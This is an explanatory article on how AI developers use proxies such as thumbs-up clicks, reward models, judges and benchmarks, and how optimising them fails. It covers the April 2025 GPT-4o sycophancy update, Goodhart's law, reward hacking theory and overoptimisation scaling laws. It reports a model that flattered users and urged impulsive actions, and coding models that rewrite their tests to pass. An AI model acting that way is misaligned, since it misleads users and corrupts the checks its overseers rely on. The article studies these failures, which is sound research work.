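# Choosing training signals and evaluators by proxy in AI development

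## What is a proxy, and where do AI developers rely on one?

A proxy in AI development is a measurable quantity that a developer uses in place of something it wants but cannot measure directly. For example, a company may want its chatbot to give true and useful answers, but nobody can check millions of answers a day. The company instead counts how often users click thumbs-up, tests the model on questions with known answers, or has a second model grade the replies. Economists and social scientists have studied such measures for half a century, mostly to understand how they fail once money or careers depend on them. AI developers depend on proxies unusually closely, because training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise a score, and developers then use other scores to decide which version to release.

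### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT had used since May 2024. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

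In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in a product that 500 million people used each week. Its longer account of 2 May explains how the training works. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write responses to prompts, rates each response by several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was sensible in that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened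 the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update also changed memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI reported no training run that left out only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

OpenAI's review before release did not catch the sycophancy, which no test in the process measured. The company runs offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats them as a proxy for how useful the model is. Those results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of everyone else. Those users seemed to like it. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects,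 a review of this sort involves hundreds of signals. A few experienced staff also talk at length with every candidate model. Some of them told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results over these impressions, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

Proxies did two different jobs in this episode. During training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks changed the model's parameters. Before release, test scores and A/B results helped people decide whether to ship the model, without changing it. A proxy can fail at either job, and both failures can have the same cause. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their metrics, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn thumbs-up clicks, so one would expect a favourable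 A/B result whether or not the answers had become more useful.

OpenAI's first list of remedies mostly concerned the model: more weight on long-term satisfaction, training and system prompts that steer away from sycophancy, and more user testing before deployment. On 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it decides on releases by adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, introducing an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is qualitative. These remedies are proxies too. A sycophancy test helps to the extent that the answers it gets wrong differ from those a thumbs-up count gets wrong.

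### The basic terms

One example will serve for most of the vocabulary. Suppose that a company is building a model to answer questions about income tax.

The *target* is what the developer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, it is correct answers that people can act on. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. A *training signal* is a score or label that changes the model's parameters during training, as when the company uses thumbs-up ratings to make popular answers more likely. An *evaluator* is a person, model, test suite or organisation that the company relies on to score a model or decide what to do with it, such as a panel of accountants who must approve each release.

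A *gold label* is a costly, more trusted judgement that the company uses to check a cheap proxy. For example, an accountant might spend half an hour reading the statute before marking one answer right or wrong. The accountant can still make a mistake, or approve a correct answthat is of no use to the person who asked, so the gold label is also an imperfect measure of the target. OpenAI raised the same concern in an explanatory post from the GPT-3 period, writing that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about.

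The *policy* is the model under training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. If the prompt asks whether a courier may deduct the cost of a bicycle, "yes" might have a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. Training changes these probabilities.

A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on preference data, that gives an output a numerical score; it might give the courier's answer a 2. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual recipe, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model then learns scores under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

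P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the courier's answer scores 2 and another answer scores 1, the formula predicts that the courier's answer will win 73 per cent of comparisons.

A *judge* is a language model that the developer prompts to grade outputs, for example by rating each tax answer from 1 to 10. Developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria: one point for naming the right rule, one for stating the deadline, one for admitting doubt where the law is unclear. A *verifier* is a program that checks an answer, such as a script that compares the tax due in the model's reply with a figure on file.

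*Best-of-n* is the simplest way to use a proxy. The developer draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, for example the best of 16 drafts of a reply. This changes the answers users see without changing the policy's parameters. In WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, even best-of-4 significantly increased how often people preferred the system's answers, and best-of-64 beat the version OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggested this was perhaps partly because the system could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

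*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from where it started. For each output of the new policy one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, and then averages over the new policy's outputs. A simple case makes the scale concrete. If the developer redraws until an answer falls into a set that the starting policy hits one time in four, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For best-of-n, with no ties in the scores, the formula is

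KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 3.2 for best-of-64. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000. Developers who want to push further than best-of-n allows train the policy itself, and the standard RLHF objective contains both quantities:

maximise: average reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. When β is near zero, training optimizes the reward model's score however far the policy moves. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting policy, where people have seen its outputs and the reward model has had examples to learn from.

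*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy without serving the target, as when the tax model learns to tell everybody that a refund is due. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the target falls. A *held-out evaluator* is one whose scores the developer never uses as a training signal. The accountants' panel is one as long as nobody trains the model on its verdicts.

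Wang and colleagues write the true objective as r* and the proxy reward as r̃, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. A reward model that marks every answer five points too low has a large gap but does no harm, because the best answer still gets the highest score. Selection depends on the order of the scores, and Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified when the proxy fails to rank outputs as the true objective would.

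### Where a developer selects by proxy

Before they have a model, developers must select its training text from more web pages than they can read. They can train a small classifier to distinguish pages they trust, such as encyclopaedia articles, from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that resemble the trusted ones. Resemblance is a proxy for the target, which is the text's value for training. The filter may discard a forum post that explains a tax rule correctly in clumsy prose, and nobody will notice that it is missing. Developers face a similar choice when they assemble example answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses. At OpenAI, some of these answers come from people and some from existing models.

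Next the developer picks the reward models, judges and verifiers whose scores will drive training, and decides how much each should count. OpenAI says the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The weights deserve as much attention as the signals because changing them can alter that behaviour even when no signal is removed. According to OpenAI, the signal that had restrained sycophancy was still present in April 2025 but had less influence than before.

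Developers also rely on a proxy when they train a model on scores. What the proxy leaves out depends on where the scores come from, and Wang and colleagues review the main sources. A reward model trained on human comparisons reduces varied, context-dependent values to one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise the score even when the content is no better. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge makes labels cheaper, but the model being trained learns to satisfy the judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences. Verifiers, which are programs that pass or fail each answer, look safer but check only narrow criteria. A suite of software tests covers only the cases its writers thought of, and a program that checks only the final figure gives a lucky guess with invented working the same reward as a sound calculation. That matters little if the developer wants only the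 right figure, but it may matter a lot if the developer wants reasoning that an accountant can follow.

A training run also produces a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters at successive moments. The last one may not be the best, so the developer scores several on a set of tests and chooses one to continue with. Developers also use test scores to choose between variants of the training process. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments independently and then merges the successful ones into a single candidate. This assumes that changes that raise the scores individually will also improve the model when combined, which apparently did not happen in the GPT-4o update.

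Release is the last of these decisions, and it differs from the others in that the developer can decide in advance which results can block it. Before May 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. A company can therefore measure a fault accurately and still release the model with it, if its release rule doesn't include that measurement.

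### The evaluator rests on a proxy too

At each of these points, someone has first chosen the evaluator, and that choice needs its own evidence. Developers commonly collect a modest number of gold labels, run the candidate judges on the same items, and keep the judge that matches the labels most often. Public benchmarks for reward models apply the same idea on a larger scale. Agreement with the labels is then a proxy for what the developer wants, which is a judge that makes good decisions about unlabelled outputs.

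Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose the tax company has 200 pairs of answers and an accountant's preference for each pair. Judge A matches the accountant on 164 pairs (82 per cent) and judge B on 158 (79 per cent). With 200 pairs, the standard error of either figure is nearly three percentage points, so a fresh set of pairs could easily reverse the ranking. More labels would fix that problem, but they would not remove a bias in the labels. Suppose that in 20 of the 200 pairs the accountant preferred the worse answer because it was more flattering. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with the accountant on 90 per cent of pairs, while a judge with exactly the same bias would agree on 100 per cent, so the company would choose the biased judge.

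The 200 labelled pairs also cover only outputs from the model as it was on the day of the exercise. Once training has changed the model, the judge has to grade kinds of answers that no labeller saw, and its old agreement rate is weak evidence of how well it grades them.

Developers can check labels against better labels, and those against better ones still, but eventually a person has to judge without a score. OpenAI's expert testers were in that position in April 2025. They had no agreement rate to support their misgivings, while the A/B test produced numbers, which may be part of why OpenAI went with the test. The testers were right in this case, but one case doesn't show that intuition should generally decide. It gives no error rate for testers, and OpenAI did not say how often such misgivings had proved unfounded.

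### Goodhart, Campbell, Kerr and Strathern

Central bankers met a version of this problem in the 1970s. They could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the money supply. In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart says that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes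 of control. The conference papers, published in 1976, include two by Goodhart (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990).

The banks had chosen their measure for its record before anything depended on it, much as the tax company chose its judge. Goodhart's explanation for the collapse, which overlaps with the Lucas critique in economics, was that people change how they behave when the authorities change how they control them. He added that authorities who have announced a target also have reasons to show success, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by those they regulate.

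The American social scientist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law while studying public programmes, arguably before Goodhart did. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the children the answers to particular test items.

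Steven Kerr describes a different problem. In his examples the reward never matched the goal, so there was no good correlation to break. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), first published in 1975, describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were underpaid wrote angry letters, while those who were overpaid mostly kept quiet, so new staff soon learned an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" A thumbs-down button misses errors in the same way, since a user who receives a pleasing falsehood has no reason to click it. Kerr's table of common follies also includes one close to sycophancy, in which managers hope for candour but reward agreement with the boss.

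The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people aim at, called the proxy above. The sentence is stronger than the evidence for it. WebGPT's answers improved when OpenAI selected them by a proxy, and Goodhart himself described his remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) supplied some of the missing analysis by distinguishing four mechanisms: selection for noise, extreme values at which old relationships fail, interventions that change the causes at work, and agents with goals of their own.

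## Why does a proxy part from its target when it is optimised?

A developer who optimises a proxy looks for outputs with unusually high scores. An output can score that high because it is good or because something else raises its score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which differ in what that something else is and call for different remedies. In their basic model, a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal sets a threshold and accepts only states whose proxy value exceeds it. The tax company does this whenever it keeps only the answers that its reward model scores above a threshold.

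### Regressional: noise

Suppose that the company's reward model gets the quality of an answer right on average but adds a random error to each score:

proxy = target + noise

Anyone who picks high-scoring answers then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If target and noise are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero, the size of the disappointment follows from their variances. For such variables, the best prediction of the target from the proxy is a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy. Because the noise is independent of the target, the covariance is simply var(target), while the variance of the proxy is var(target) + var(noise). Hence

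expected target at proxy score x = x × var(target) / (var(target) + var(noise))

If the target and the noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of 3 predicts a quality of 1.5. If the target has variance 1 and the noise only 0.25, the fraction is 0.8 and a score of 3 predicts 2.4. The company could move from the first case to the second by averaging four independent ratings of each answer, which divides the noise variance by four. Four ratings from the same biased judge would help much less.

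The formula can change a decision when some scores come from noisier measures than others. An answer that scores 3 on the noisy measure has an expected quality of 1.5, slightly below the 1.6 expected of an answer that scores 2 on the precise one. When a single measure scores every answer, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. The top-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality, although the company should expect that quality to be lower than the score.

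Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a slightly more general version of the formula and also conclude that if this is the only mechanism, the true reward must rise whenever the proxy reward does. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so they inferred that either the noise had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved. The distribution matters because, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), errors with heavy enough tails can make further selection useless or harmful. The noise assumed in the formula therefore cannot by itself explain overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes as an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

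The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which criticises the taxonomy, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this mechanism. That seems fair, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, whereas here the line relating score to quality has the same slope at a score of 3 as at 1.

### Extremal: unfamiliar outputs

Very high scores may come from outputs unlike any the developer examined when it decided to trust the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this problem. In one, the developer has fitted too simple a relationship to a limited range of data. In the other, the relationship changes beyond some point, as when wind too strong for an instrument makes its readings too low.

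Some invented numbers illustrate the first version. Suppose the quality of a tax answer is 4L − L²/2, where L is its length in hundreds of words. Answers then improve up to 400 words, as they cover more of the rule, and get worse after that, as readers struggle to follow them. The company's labelled answers are all either 100 words long, with a quality of 3.5, or 200 words long, with a quality of 6. The straight line 2.5L + 1 fits these labels perfectly.

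| Length in words | Score from the line | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 6 | 6 |
| 400 | 11 | 8 |
| 800 | 21 | 0 |

Training towards a higher score improves the answers at first and then makes them worse. Wang and colleagues write that, in large models, strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial correlates of quality, such as verbosity, dominate the score.

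The company needs either labels for the long answers its policy has begun to write or a limit on how far the policy may move from the answers people have checked. The KL penalty in RLHF imposes such a limit. More ratings of short answers would not help, because those labels contain no noise to average away.

### Causal: producing the sign without the substance

Suppose the company finds that answers which cite a section of the tax code are more often correct, probably because careful research produces both the citation and the right answer. Preferring answers with citations is sensible as long as the company only chooses among answers its model would have written anyway. Once it trains the model to add a citation to every answer, the citation no longer indicates research. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal" only for cases like this, in which someone intervenes in the process that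 linked the proxy to the goal.

The intervention can occur at several points. A teacher who alters the marks in the register changes only the metric, while one who drills pupils in exam technique changes a shared cause of their results in two different tests. Those results will probably correlate less well afterwards. The drilling need not harm the pupils, though more of it may help less than the first lessons did. Drilling a model in the format of a multiple-choice benchmark should have much the same effect.

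An experiment can reveal this problem even when the correlation in existing data is high. The company could take 200 finished answers, add plausible citations without changing anything else, and have both the accountants and the reward model score them again. If only the reward model's scores go up, training on them will produce citations that don't improve the answers. The company could then reward something closer to the research itself, such as whether the cited section supports the answer.

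### Adversarial: someone else's goals

The remaining mechanism involves another agent, who knows or guesses the proxy and has different aims. For example, if the classifier keeps web pages that resemble an encyclopaedia, a marketing firm that wants its products in the training text can write its advertisements in that style. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of such behaviour, the regulator's metric is its goal plus an error X, and the agent promotes its own interest specifically where X is large. Even if the firm's advertisements are unrelated to the classifier's errors across the whole web, they will be over-represented among the pages the classifier keeps, because high-scoring pages tend to have large errors.

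In a different case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, the regulator itself creates the incentive. The name comes from a story (possibly untrue) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Similarly, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite them, which Wang and colleagues list among the hacks of models that act in software environments. Whether such a model has "goals" is open to dispute, and one could equally classify a rewritten test as causal, since it changes the metric directly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use.

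The category does help in choosing remedies. If a flaw in the proxy does harm by accident, correcting the flaw may be enough. An agent that gains from high scores will look for the next flaw, so the developer also has to restrict what the agent knows about the evaluator and what it can alter. For a coding model, that could mean storing the tests where the model has no write permission and keeping some of them out of training.

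### When the proxy omits something

The last three mechanisms can reverse the relation between proxy and target, but the taxonomy doesn't cover when this happens. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about one common defect, a proxy that leaves out some of what people value. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs, and every attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine steadily improves a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

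If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the process could not yet have converged.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. The designers optimise a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement. The system might first pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a utility of 20. The proxy has risen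 from 6 to 10 by then, but it can keep rising until the system reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility has fallen to 14.1, well below the initial 18.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition, compactness, for when the damage has no limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states within the resource limit that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, optimising the proxy leaves utility below that level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

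One proposed remedy is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged while it improves the others. Another is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use.

### How rarely two rewards are safe to exchange

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The rewards are *unhackable* if no such switch exists.

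Their illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the two rooms together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more points than another while being worth less to the owner.

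That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans the kitchen every day with one that tosses a coin each morning and cleans the attic on heads. The coin-tosser averages 0.5 on the proxy and the other robot scores 0, but the owner gets 0.5 from the coin-tosser and 1 from the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both put all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If small adjustments in every direction are possible, two rewards with different weights will order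 some pair of neighbouring policies differently. With a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

A learned reward model can't be expected to be equivalent to its target, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that such models are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion goes further than the theorem, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never visit. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable if a robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though no one expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Developers mostly want to know whether the model is worse after training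 than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy, and proves under its assumptions that the proxy is not hackable relative to them.

### What happens at the boundary

Hackable proxies often do no harm, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation of what separates the harmful cases. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

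In a simple example, the tax model divides a fixed amount of effort between clear wording, x, and checking the law, y. Since x + y cannot exceed 1, the possible values form a triangle. The reward model gives wording twice the weight of checking, so the proxy is 2x + y. The company cares twice as much about checking as about wording, so the target is x + 2y. The directions in which the proxy and the target increase fastest are about 37 degrees apart.

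Training starts at x = 0, y = 0 and follows the proxy's direction. Both scores rise until the effort runs out at x = 2/3, y = 1/3, where the proxy is 1.67 and the target is 1.33. From there, training can improve the proxy only by moving along the boundary, which shifts effort from checking to wording. At x = 1, y = 0, the proxy has reached 2 and the target has dropped to 1. The reward model stayed the same throughout. The boundary forced a turn, and the new direction happened to lead away from the target. Not every turn does this, and it is less likely when the angle between proxy and target is small. But real problems have boundaries with many faces, and each new face that training meets adds another risk of such a turn.

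Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy lowers the target in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They drew a true reward at random as the target, blended it in steps with another random reward to get proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure can't serve as a failure rate for language models, because it depends on how they generated the rewards, and a reward model trained on human preferences is not a random blend. But it does show that the true reward often doesn't fall even when the proxy differs from it.

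Their geometry also gives a rule for stopping. The developer must first put an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target, perhaps by comparing the proxy with expert judgements. Training stops when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than the sine of that limit times the length of the proxy's gradient. In the triangle this threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or about 1.34. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the slide only 0.71, so training stops at the corner, just before the target falls.

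The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against a drop for every target within the permitted angle. If the company's true weights had been 3 for wording and 2 for checking, stopping at the corner would have missed the gain from sliding along the edge.

### Does every imperfect proxy fail?

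Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional error "cannot be avoided", because any inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail, is false if read literally. A reward model that scores every answer five points too low is always inexact, yet a policy that maximises its average score also maximises average quality. In the geometry of Karwowski and colleagues, the angle between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim does hold for metrics with independent noise, which is how they model the mechanism. Even for these metrics, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats the error as unavoidable only when optimisation is unconstrained.

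The constant error is harmless only when scores are compared with each other. If the company releases any model that averages above 80, scores that are five points too low can block a good one. A five-point error at every step of a task also does harm when the model can choose how many steps to take, because a penalty per step rewards finishing early.

A small error in a proxy does not guarantee a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which a final goal gives a large reward M, but an agent that collects it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at an intermediate goal. An agent that maximises average proxy reward stays at the intermediate goal permanently. The loss depends on which choices the error changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general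 point that the effect of stronger optimisation depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that proxies often fail but thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have given the wrong condition for it. His example is a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so optimisation always ends near x = 4.25, y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world starts at x = 3, y = 3, where utility is 6, but a slight gain if it starts at x = 2, y = 2, where utility is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far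 enough, and here it cannot fall below zero.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes too much, because it fails for every utility function with a lower bound. One can compress the utilities in the example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Optimisation then leads to exactly the same mistake, although compactness no longer holds.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every best feasible state leave at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stronger and concerns the starting point. It requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the present state. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing.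 The start at 3, 3 satisfies Actual Balance and the start at 2, 2 does not, which matches what happens to utility. If either condition holds before the squeezing, it still holds afterwards.

In the same example, the best feasible state has a utility of about 6.64, so maximising the proxy instead of the target loses 2.4 in utility. Measuring and optimising the target directly is therefore worthwhile if the resources this takes would reduce utility by no more than 2.4. Maximising the proxy from the starting point (2, 2) still gives higher utility than doing nothing, so a developer who cannot obtain the better measure has reason to use the proxy.

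Neth's argument doesn't conflict with the example of the reward model whose scores are five points too low, because that model leaves out no features. The argument also doesn't directly cover a proxy that includes every feature but gives them the wrong weights, like the one in the triangle example, though such a proxy can fail too. Actual Balance seems plausible for many AI proxies. A language model that has learned from good examples already answers with some accuracy, and no gain in charm would make up for losing all of that accuracy. But the argument covers only where optimisation ends, so it can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins.

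Neth therefore recommends stopping when true utility starts to fall, then looking for a better proxy. The developer needs to know less for this than for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revisions, which require knowing how much each attribute matters at each moment. But the developer must still notice the fall, which can be hard because some harms appear late or have other causes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result by limiting the agent's capabilities instead. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But even a proxy with little information can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

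## How much optimisation can a proxy bear?

A developer who plans to stop optimising when true quality starts to fall needs a rough idea of when that will be. Early experience at OpenAI suggested that, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically took the policy about 10 nats from its starting point before the true objective began to decline. Checking this carefully with people is expensive because the differences in quality are often small and someone has to measure them at many points during training.

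### Curves from a simulated judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the expense of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any output without human judgements, they could track the gold score as the proxy score rose.

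The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy scores zero, two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient *a* determines the early gains, and *b* determines how quickly they erode. Both differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, while *a* hardly depended on the reward model's size under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

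For example, with hypothetical coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where d² = 6.25 nats.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples use less than a third of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak but achieve 79 per cent of the possible gain. Even 60,000 samples lose only a little of that gain. The KL column uses the earlier best-of-n formula, which is an upper bound when outputs tie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) credits the bound to Beirami and colleagues.

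Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 at about 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting value by 55 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a trillion trillion samples to reach 55 nats.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement and the same damage, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. The results looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores. They also tested a 6-billion-parameter policy alongside their usual 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

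The simulation leaves out labellers' mistakes, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. A real policy can exploit both the labellers' mistakes and the reward model's, so it could start getting worse at what people actually want earlier than these curves suggest.

The same rise and fall appears in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold judgement and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

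### How the limit grows with feedback

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposed such a rule. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

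√min(log M, K)

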